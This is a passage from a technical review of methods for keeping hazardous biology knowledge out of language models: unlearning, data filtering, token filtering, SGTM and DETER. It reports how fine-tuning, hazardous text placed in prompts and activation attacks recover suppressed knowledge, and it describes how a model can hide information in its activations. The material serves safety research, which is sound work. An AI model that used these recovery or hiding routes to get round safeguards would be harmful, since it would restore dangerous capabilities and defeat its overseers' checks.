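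A model can hide an answer in this way because its output stays the same when every token's raw score rises or falls by the same amount. If the model encodes the answer in a direction that moves all the scores together, the output will not reveal it, but a decoder can still read it from the activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues express this as two bounds:

information in the activations ≥ ½ ln(1 + N/τ²)

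information in the output ≤ ε² × v

N measures how widely the signal varies between answers, τ² is the variance of the noise in the same direction, and v is the variance of the signal. ε measures how unevenly the final scores respond to the signal. When ε is 0, the output contains no information about the answer, however strong the signal is inside the model. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about the noise and shows only that the signal can be hidden this way, while the evidence that this happens comes from the decoders.

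That evidence has a weakness on WMDP because the benchmark contains near-duplicate questions. A decoder could learn some test answers from related questions in its training set unless the researchers removed them first. Deeb and Roger created their smaller set to avoid this.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, PARS, which trains the model so that such decoders fail. They tested it for relearning on TOFU and on MUSE's news articles, but not on hazardous biology. On TOFU it matched negative preference optimization (NPO), a widely used unlearning method. After 75 steps of retraining on the news articles, its score for word-for-word recall was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to resist relearning. That is about 35% lower, although the paper reports 61%.

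### Methods that claim better resistance

Several papers from 2026 report that hazardous knowledge does not return after further training. These results call for caution because developers often test their own methods leniently. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observe that papers on tamper resistance often claim their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in tests by other teams is several hundred.

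Counting the points a model regains also isn't enough. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same retraining to models treated with many unlearning methods. The methods that looked best before retraining generally regained the most, with RMU on Zephyr-7B regaining about 28 percentage points. Methods that had barely changed the model regained essentially nothing because they had removed nothing.

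Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, argue that unlearning is fragile because it recruits previously inactive weights to suppress an answer. Their method, FDCU, limits how much it changes weights that were not helping to produce the answer and weights that matter for general knowledge. Sondej and colleagues argue instead that fine-tuning easily reverses existing unlearning methods because both change the weights along many of the same directions. When they simulated fine-tuning on the forgotten subject, 34% of the weight change they analyzed fell along the 50 strongest directions in the model's activations on hazardous text. Existing unlearning methods put 33–41% of their changes there, while RepSelect put only about 6% there. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a component called BECON to the unlearning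 method NPO.

The table shows how long each method's developers retrained the model on material about hazardous biology. An epoch is one pass through the retraining text.

| Method | Model | Retraining | Result afterward | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with BECON | Zephyr-7B | Up to 60 samples | 36% accuracy | 63% for NPO alone |
| FDCU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 epochs on a fifth of the forget set | 32.5% accuracy, up from 31.9% | 52.4% for gradient ascent, up from 37.6% |
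| RepSelect | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 epochs on 282 texts | 3.3% answer probability, up from 1.7% | See below |

*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that adding its method, UMU, to RMU on a model with 3 billion weights reduces how much WMDP knowledge returns after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. The treated model also became better at learning a new task with news articles. This check is useful because a safeguard that made all further training fail would take away much of the benefit of an open-weight model.

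FDCU appeared to do very well, but on a test that was probably mild. The FDCU paper also reports results for ELM, on the same Llama model that Che and colleagues used. ELM's biology score rose by 9 points, from 32.2% to 41.2%, whereas in the tests by Che and colleagues it rose by 47 points, back to the level of the unmodified model. The two teams may have applied ELM differently, but FDCU could still fail the harsher tests that Che and colleagues used.

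RepSelect has the strongest published evidence of resisting retraining. Sondej and colleagues tested it on three models and five sets of unwanted knowledge or behavior. In all 15 combinations, the reduction in answer probability that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large as for the best competing method. For biology, the retraining texts and the 95 test questions came from separate parts of the data, much like T and V. Retraining tailored to how RepSelect works recovered less than ordinary retraining did.

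However, the researchers chose the settings for every method, including their own, to give the lowest score after this same kind of retraining. This is fair to the competing methods but doesn't show how well RepSelect would work under conditions it was not tuned for. The FDCU paper offers some outside support for the general approach. In its test of CIR, which works on a similar principle, retraining raised the biology score by only one point, from 32.4% to 33.4%, though this was the same light retraining that ELM had partly withstood.

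## Models trained from scratch on filtered text

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous material, so a low test score may not mean the knowledge is gone. Filtering the pretraining data removes this doubt for the documents the filter catches, because the model never trains on those documents. But a filter may miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones, and anyone who has the removed text can still teach it to the finished model.

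### Why researchers train models in pairs

To measure the effect of filtering, researchers train two models from scratch with the same number of weights, the same settings and the same amount of text, but filter the text for only one of them. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference in their hazard scores must then be an effect of the filter. Comparing a filtered model with another company's unfiltered one would reveal little about filtering, because the two would also differ in size, design, training text and much else, any of which could explain a gap in their scores.

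Deleting documents leaves the filtered model with less text to learn from, which could lower its scores for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues kept the amount of training text equal by repeating some of the remaining text. Developers can also start from a larger pool of documents. In both cases, comparing the filtered and unfiltered models measures the effect of replacing the flagged documents with more unflagged text.

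Filtered models can also help researchers study relearning. Giving a filtered model the same fine-tuning as an unlearned model of the same size shows how fast such a model learns the subject when it starts with almost no knowledge of it. This indicates how much of the unlearned model's recovery could be new learning rather than knowledge that unlearning left in place.

Such pairs are rare because each model needs its own full pretraining run. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, and the models trained were much smaller than commercial ones.

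### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its text

Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens. Half of the final stage was more web text, and most of the rest was scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. The team included a large share of science so that the unfiltered model would learn enough hazardous biology for the filter to make a difference.

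The filter starts with a keyword screen, a simple text search that runs on ordinary processors. To build the keyword list, the team had a language model extract specialist terms from about 15,000 of the biology papers in WMDP's forget set, then discard the terms with no bearing on biological risk. A document fails the screen if it contains at least two of the remaining 6,178 terms. Of the pretraining documents, 91.58% passed.

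Documents that fail can go to a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on almost 200,000 labeled documents. Nearly all the expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier also recognize the knowledge in other forms.

The two main filtered models differ in whether the team used the classifier in the final training stage. For the "strong filter" model, the team used the keyword screen alone and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. For the "weak filter" model, the team filtered the pretraining documents in the same way but sent the flagged final-stage documents to the classifier, which let about half of them through.

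Filtering added little to the cost of training. The team counted arithmetic operations for its most expensive version, which used the classifier in both stages:

training = 8.32 × 6.86 billion weights × 550 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

filtering ≈ 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations

filtering / training ≈ 0.83%

The factor 8.32 is the number of operations the team measured per weight and token. For the weak filter, the share was 0.61%. In the version that used the most compute, about half of the operations went into writing extra examples for the classifier, and that amount need not grow with the model.

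The filtering took little compute, but it wrongly removed a lot of text. In a labeled test set, the keyword screen caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A random sample of the documents the classifier rejected includes an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid-19 pandemic, a news story about oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, states that the pipeline removed "only the relevant materials", but the paper acknowledges that the filters probably have high false-positive rates. The team did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real training text because labeling enough of it would have been too much work.

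### Scores at release

The table compares the unfiltered model with the two main filtered ones. The guess-resistant questions and the cloze version both come from WMDP's biology part, and test-taking skill helps less on them. Among the general tests, PIQA covers common sense about physical objects, LAMBADA requires the model to predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag requires it to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Figures in brackets are corrected for chance.

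| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, guess-resistant questions | 43.0% (24%) | 35.4% (14%) | 34.0% (12%) |
| Hazard, cloze version | 36.3% (15%) | 24.4% (−1%) | 26.8% (2%) |
| MMLU | 44.9% (27%) | 43.2% (24%) | 44.8% (26%) |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The weak filter halved the corrected score on the guess-resistant questions and removed nearly all the knowledge that the cloze version could detect. Only the cloze score is close to random chance, although O'Brien and colleagues describe the hazard scores that way in their summary. On the guess-resistant questions, the weak-filter model still scores nine points above guessing, and sampling error on 868 questions is only about three points. Some of the nine points may be leftover test-taking skill. The rest is probably knowledge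 from documents the filter missed, or answers a model can work out from ordinary biology.

Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain why the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model's 43% on the guess-resistant questions. The team trained only one model for each version of the filter, but all four models, including two that used other combinations of the screen and the classifier, scored between 34% and 37%.

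Filtering hardly changed general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter appears to raise the average of the four general tests, but nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA. The paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47% in this comparison but 52% elsewhere, so the gain is probably mostly noise.

The team reported biology separately from the rest of MMLU, but it excluded virology and medical genetics, the subjects most at risk, from its main biology score because those questions overlap too much with WMDP. RMU did its worst damage in virology. The team claims no loss only for abilities unrelated to the hazard, and it doesn't show how much ordinary virology the filtered models learned. The models may have learned very little, since the keyword screen catches almost all papers on such topics.

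O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand deliberate disturbances of its activations. At release, these methods did about as well as filtering. Circuit breaking scored slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering scored slightly better on the cloze version. Neither defense was better against every kind of prompt designed to draw out the knowledge.

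### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The methods' results diverged when the team fine-tuned the models on all 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This is a demanding test because the forget set includes papers that experts used to write the WMDP questions.

After a small amount of fine-tuning, the model with circuit breaking was back at the unfiltered model's hazard score. The filtered models' scores also rose, but much more slowly, and at the end they were still below the unfiltered model's. The paper describes this as more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards.

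O'Brien and colleagues count a filtered model as tamper-resistant if its hazard score stays below the unfiltered model's, and they don't expect it to resist an unlimited amount of good training data. But in Oxford's press release, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The rising scores contradict his claim, at least for proxy knowledge.

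The team then repeated the fine-tuning with encyclopedia text. Circuit breaking again failed quickly, but the filtered models' hazard scores did not rise. This result is easier to interpret than the first because general encyclopedia text teaches a model little or no specialist virology. The knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must already have been in the weights, and the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover. The result also suggests that filtering protects against benign relearning.

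In the revised paper, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on withheld material, using the 80,000 final-stage documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous. The weak-filter model remained resistant. These documents raised hazard scores less than the same number of tokens from the WMDP papers did, so the main experiment was the harder test.

The paper concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, so the protection depends mainly on how hard it is to obtain good training text. Nobody knows how much of that text an attacker would need to teach a model real hazardous knowledge rather than proxy knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, that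 the resistance measured in these models may not come from the missing information. Developers could go beyond filtering by actively suppressing a subject during pretraining, which Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found, in *DETER*, makes the subject harder to learn later than filtering alone does.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model trained without a fact can still use it to answer questions if the fact appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues measured how much this matters with an open-book test.

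Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a four-option question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers in WMDP's forget set. Its instructions were to write questions that an expert could answer from memory, a non-expert would find hard, and anyone could answer after reading the abstract. In the closed-book version, the prompt to the tested model contains only the question. In the open-book version, it also contains the abstract, as if a search tool had found exactly the right page.

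The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version and almost as well as the unfiltered model in the open-book version. The small remaining gap suggests that background knowledge helps a model use what it reads. A real search tool would also return irrelevant and contradictory pages, so filtering might hinder a user somewhat more in practice than in this test.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely solved this problem, because it disrupts the model's activations whether the hazardous information comes from the weights or the prompt. Models with both defenses could not reliably answer questions about an abstract included in the prompt. They also resisted attacks that put sample questions in the prompt or directly disturbed their activations better than models with one defense, and did about as well on the other tests. But such a model would be useless to a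 virologist who wanted help with a paper, and the general tests would not reveal this loss.

After the team fine-tuned the models, all of them did well on the open-book test, even those with both defenses, so none withstood the two attacks combined. Fine-tuning disables circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies the information that was filtered out of the training data. Combining the defenses is still useful for a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune. Its developer could also use the filtered model's open-book ability by keeping the sensitive papers in a separate database that only trusted scientists can access.

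In a footnote, the paper argues that giving a model search tools adds little danger, because a person who can have a model search for hazardous information can also search for it directly. This is reasonable for a chatbot that looks up a fact and repeats it. The argument is weaker if the user can't understand the search results, or if the model goes on to plan and carry out a long piece of work.

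The lead author has since withdrawn this argument, which the paper makes in a footnote. In a fall 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) wrote that he had given too much weight to the chatbots of summer 2025. He said that although he can program well, he still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He also worried that the paper had painted a "too rosy" picture by stressing what filtering can do when it should have stressed that filtering is not enough for open-weight models. His change of view does not affect the paper's experiments.

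### Training on false documents

Teaching a model false information might hinder an attacker more than only withholding true information, because the attacker would have to correct the model's mistakes as well as fill the gaps in its knowledge. Researchers at Anthropic had already shown on a smaller scale that fine-tuning on invented documents can change what a model treats as true.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite WMDP's biology forget set in two ways. One version changed the advanced details but would still look plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced the hazardous content with school-level cell biology so thoroughly that it was close to nonsense. They mixed these documents into the final training stage of two of their filtered models.

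Neither version gave a convincing improvement over filtering alone. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the hazardous material during fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on most other tests their hazard scores were as high or higher. The team suggests that the models may have gained a better grasp of how the questions work, and that the documents may have failed to create any consistent false belief. The rewriting model handled each paper separately, so its documents could contradict one another.

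The team also tried a related idea in much smaller models, training them on replies that appeared to comply with harmful requests but gave wrong instructions. This was largely ineffective too. A carefully planned set of consistent falsehoods might work better, but it would be expensive to write, and a model that confidently states falsehoods about pathogens could mislead a doctor or a student.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

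Chen, Tucker and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, also in August 2025 (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Their filter covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. They too trained pairs of models from scratch, and they drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models in a pair were trained on the same number of documents.

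Much of their work went into choosing a classifier. They had no labeled documents to test candidates on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful examples and MMLU science questions to produce the harmless ones. The researchers then calculated each classifier's F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. F1 is high only if both are high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the forbidden content, had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task had an F1 of 0.94.

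Running Sonnet on all the training text would have cost too much, so the team tried the small classifier alone, the small classifier with a list of hazardous names, and a two-step version that combined the classifier with Sonnet. Filtering with the two-step version slightly raised the trained model's score on hazard questions, even though that version looked best on F1 scores. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, so the team chose the small classifier alone.

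Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt can't capture the definition of harm as well as labeled examples can. A classifier's accuracy on a clean test set was a poor guide to what its filter would do. The problem showed up only in the models trained on the filtered text, which is a strong argument for training such models when testing a filter.

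At the setting the team selected, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of ±0.4 points on each. The announcement describes this as a 33% reduction, because it measures accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

share of the score kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

reduction = 1 − 0.67 = 0.33

Subtracting the chance level is the right way to compare the two models, but it magnifies uncertainty when both scores are close to chance. If the true scores lay at opposite ends of their margins of error, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The raw score fell by 2.9 points, or about 9%. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the same formula gives *Deep Ignorance* a reduction of 42% with the weak filter and 46% with the strong one.

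The unfiltered Anthropic model also had very little hazardous knowledge for a filter to remove. Its score of 33.7%, corrected for chance, is equivalent to answering about one question in nine without guessing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about filtering for models that would otherwise have a lot of this knowledge.

The team looked for losses in MMLU, mathematics, prose, code and natural science. For prose and code, it compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text:

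score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

A score of 1 means no change, and a filtered model whose perplexity was 5% higher would score 0.95. At the selected setting, none of the benign scores fell significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy. The natural science questions came from MMLU's chemistry and biology subjects, where the team had found that overly aggressive filtering does most of its damage. The team appears to have picked this setting after comparing several on the same tests, so the balance between hazard and benefit may look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

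Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning their models on hazardous text to future work, and they did not test whether the models could use hazardous information in a prompt. Their result therefore supports the claim that filtering reduces what a model learns, but it doesn't show that the reduction lasts. Their filter covered chemical weapons, but they reported a single hazard score, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction, if any, was in chemistry.

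### From small models to large ones

Both experiments used models much weaker than was standard at the time. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 53% on WMDP biology, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size that Meta had trained on far more text. Anthropic described its model only as medium-sized. A stronger model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, or work out some of the missing facts from general chemistry and biology.

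One reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a capable enough model could reconstruct the filtered-out knowledge, and that preventing this would mean removing basic science or weakening the model's reasoning. The models in these experiments are too weak to show whether this is true. O'Brien now thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while, but expects it to fail as models improve.

Because the main models in *Deep Ignorance* were not chatbots, the results don't show how much help a user could get from a long exchange. The models also couldn't process images, and the filter's classifier was trained only on English documents, so it might miss the same knowledge in another language.

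The filter was also unusually well suited to the test, because its keywords came from WMDP's forget set. If experts had not yet labeled papers on a hazard, a developer would have to build the keyword list and the classifier from poorer material, and would probably remove less of the hazardous knowledge.

Some developers of specialized biology models already depend on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it the "safeguard of choice" for models trained on biological sequences. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and people, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Results for language models don't automatically apply to sequence models, because sequence models learn patterns in molecules rather than facts in prose.

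### Facts and attitudes

Filtering has a much less consistent record with toxic language, such as insults and slurs. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at recognizing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on more toxic text were more toxic at first, but they represented toxicity more distinctly in their activations, and their toxicity was easier to reduce through further training or other corrections. Too much toxic text appeared to weaken this advantage.

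O'Brien and colleagues examined two chat-trained models from Maini and others, each with 1.7 billion weights. One had been trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. Compared with the unfiltered model, it was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning that taught it to comply with harmful requests, and it was much easier to make it comply by putting examples of compliance in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped both models.

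The researchers explain the contrast by separating knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. A specialist fact is precise and appears in few documents. Suppose only a dozen training documents give the height of a particular lighthouse. If a filter removes all twelve, the model has no way to derive the height, even from what it learns about other lighthouses.

Unlike hazardous biological or chemical knowledge, rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts. A model can assemble it from ordinary words and the quarrels in novels and news reports, and a few examples in a prompt are enough to demonstrate the style. A model may also need examples of rudeness in its training text to recognize and avoid it. If so, filtering them out would remove some of what the model needs to behave well.

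This account fits the evidence, but O'Brien and colleagues call it speculation. The experiments behind it also differ in more than the kind of text they filtered, since the toxicity tests used different attacks on smaller models from other teams. A fair comparison would filter facts from one model's training text and toxicity from another's, and keep everything else the same.

Filtering also seems able to shift a model's propensities somewhat. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), removing discussion of AI from the training text made models less likely to choose misaligned actions, meaning ones that conflict with what people want from an AI system. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, at about 1% of the training text, reduced misaligned choices far more.

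A developer may want a model that lacks hazardous knowledge but still refuses to work with a dangerous paper that a user pastes in. To refuse, the model must recognize the danger. If hazardous biology is like toxicity in this respect, a model that has seen almost none of it may be worse at telling an alarming request from a routine one. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor Anthropic's experiment tested refusals of hazardous biology requests, so it is still unclear whether filtering makes them less accurate.

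## Experiments that use medicine or general biology as a stand-in

Small models know so little about hazardous biology that they score near 25% on WMDP, the score expected from guessing, with or without filtering. WMDP therefore can't be used to test a filter on them, and few researchers can pay to train larger models. Some researchers instead choose a harmless subject that small models do learn, such as medicine or general biology, and treat it as if it were the hazard. This lets them train many models, compare methods and see how the results change with size.

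In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closely related subject to keep. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Even the largest did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to a selection of educational web pages. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They judged their models too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

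### Removing words instead of documents

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment keep or delete whole documents. Rathi and Radford's data include a page praising hydroponic farming that mentions foodborne illness in one sentence. A document filter must either delete the whole page or keep the medical sentence, whereas a token-level filter can remove only the medical words.

Mixed pages like this are common. By the researchers' count, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore deletes about as much non-medical text as medical text, and it still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

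Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. Masking leaves the medical words in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also skips that training, but replaces the words with a placeholder so the model never sees them. Removal makes the surrounding text less coherent but gave stronger results.

Because labeling single words by hand would take too long, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of narrower features, and had a language model pick out the features related to medicine. They labeled words as medical if they strongly activated several of these features, along with some neighboring words. The researchers then trained a small classifier to imitate these labels across the whole training text. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89.

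One experiment compared the two kinds of filter using models with 521 million weights, trained on text from which between 3% and 50% of the tokens had been filtered. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical papers, the one trained with token filtering was better at predicting biology papers.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford convert it into computing power. Let C be the compute used to train a filtered model, and C₀ the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. Then

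slowdown = C / C₀

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. A model trained without filtering could therefore match the token-filtered model on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

These figures can be converted to model sizes. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of the number of weights. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. Since 22 million is well below the smallest size in the main series, the 7,000 figure may rely on extrapolating the measured curve.

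A modest difference in loss can also produce a large slowdown, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss about 50% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss about 17% higher.

The question tests measure the effect more directly. After token filtering, the largest model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology score dropped slightly, and its scores on other subjects did not drop noticeably. The researchers also trained it to chat and gave it health questions that people often search for. A language model graded its answers as about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. For example, one version said that a cold differs from Covid in being "characterized by a lack of heat".

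Filtering has to start early to work this well. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting it 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective.

Someone with medical text can fine-tune a finished model with far less compute than pretraining takes, and the results above don't measure how much fine-tuning it would take to teach the model medicine. Rathi and Radford measured this separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. At the largest size, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, which the paper's introduction rounds to a tenfold advantage. The masking model needed three times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the document-filtered model only one and a half times as many. The RMU model had the highest medical loss at the start, but most of it disappeared within a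 few steps.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that attributes Covid to the weather would be safer if it refused to answer. The earlier studies of toxic language suggested that filtering might make refusal harder. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then testing them on new examples of each.

The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The model with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering did poorly, because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

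The researchers suggest that refusing medicine is easier than recognizing toxicity. A model with medicine removed can learn to separate words it was trained to predict from words it was not, but toxic sentences use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. That would also explain why simple classifiers reading the activations of small token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all of medicine, but would struggle to make it refuse one branch and answer another.

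The ordinary requests in this test covered subjects that the filter had left in the training text. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that refuses medical requests from one that refuses requests about anything unfamiliar, which would include many harmless questions.

### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text before training, so Shilov and colleagues wanted a method that would still work if some labels were wrong. In their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), the developer reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and deletes that part after training. In the Wikipedia model, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Attention heads combine information from different words, while hidden units process each word separately.

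During pretraining, the developer sorts the text into three groups. Text confidently labeled as covering the unwanted subject updates only the reserved weights. For text confidently labeled as harmless, the developer switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to predict that text without them. The remaining text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

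The method tolerates missed labels because once the reserved weights handle most of the unwanted subject, unlabeled text on that subject mainly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this with models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled, or 144 million tokens, all of which a filter with the same labels would have let through. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. That percentage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

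Spanish is an easy case because most of its words never appear in English stories, whereas biology shares far more vocabulary with related subjects. The labels for the Wikipedia test came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which assigned 3.7% of the text to biology. The test compared SGTM with a weak filter that deleted the biology articles and a strict one that also deleted medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each method's compute penalty, which is the share of its training compute that an unfiltered model could do without and still match the model trained with that method.

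| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A penalty of 95% means a 20-fold slowdown, and 99% means a 100-fold slowdown, but because of rounding, 99% could represent anything from about 67-fold to 200-fold. SGTM removed the most biology and did less damage to the neighboring subjects than the strict filter, but more than the weak one. The filters improved general knowledge because the researchers replaced the deleted articles with more training on the others. SGTM made general training slightly less efficient. The pattern was much the same when Shilov and colleagues made "Military and Warfare" the unwanted subject instead.

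The recovery results are less favorable to SGTM than its 99% penalty suggests. The SGTM model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology to return to the unfiltered model's biology loss, compared with 13 million for RMU, 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for the strict filter. Among models with equal general knowledge, SGTM needed about as many tokens as the weak filter. Its loss also fell faster than the weak filter's at first, which the researchers interpret as a sign that some of the biology was only superficially erased. SGTM therefore resists fine-tuning no better than filtering does, and the main argument for using it is its tolerance of bad labels.

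In principle, the method also produces two models from one training run, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. With the main settings, the full model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85% before any deletion. Looser settings cut this penalty to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was then 88%, somewhat below the penalty from filtering.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) develop this use further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* with GRAM, a method that gives each category of sensitive knowledge its own removable module. One model can then approximate several models with different filters. They report that GRAM works in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model.

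### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, first removes the documents a classifier rates most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. The model pretrains on the rest, but at regular intervals it takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. This adds about 2% to the compute needed for pretraining.

Gradient ascent damages finished models, but during pretraining it outperformed the six alternatives that Glarou and Jaggi tried. This may be because the ordinary training between gradient ascent steps keeps repairing the model's other abilities.

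The table shows results for models with about 1 billion weights. The first three columns give the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model, so a high number is good for medicine and bad elsewhere. The last column gives how much medical text is needed to regain the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

| | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to regain medical loss |
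|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Relearning took 20 times as much text after DETER as after document filtering alone. DETER did some harm to biology, but most of that came from the filter. On school and college biology questions, DETER raised the loss by 0.59, which means that the model gave each token of the right answer a probability about 1.8 times lower on average (e^0.59 ≈ 1.8). Filtering alone made it about 1.6 times lower. On medical questions, DETER made it about 60 times lower. The harm to biology was worse in the smallest model, where DETER raised the loss by 1.01, twice as much as the filter did.

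These biology questions may understate the loss in the subjects closest to medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi tested the models on research abstracts, they made a separate group for microbiology, immunology, toxicology and five other fields close to medicine. DETER harmed performance on this group more than on any other biology test.

The 20-fold gain is also measured from a very small number, since after document filtering alone, fine-tuning restored the model's medical loss within two or three steps. Even DETER's 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the pretraining text, and every method in the study failed during the tests.

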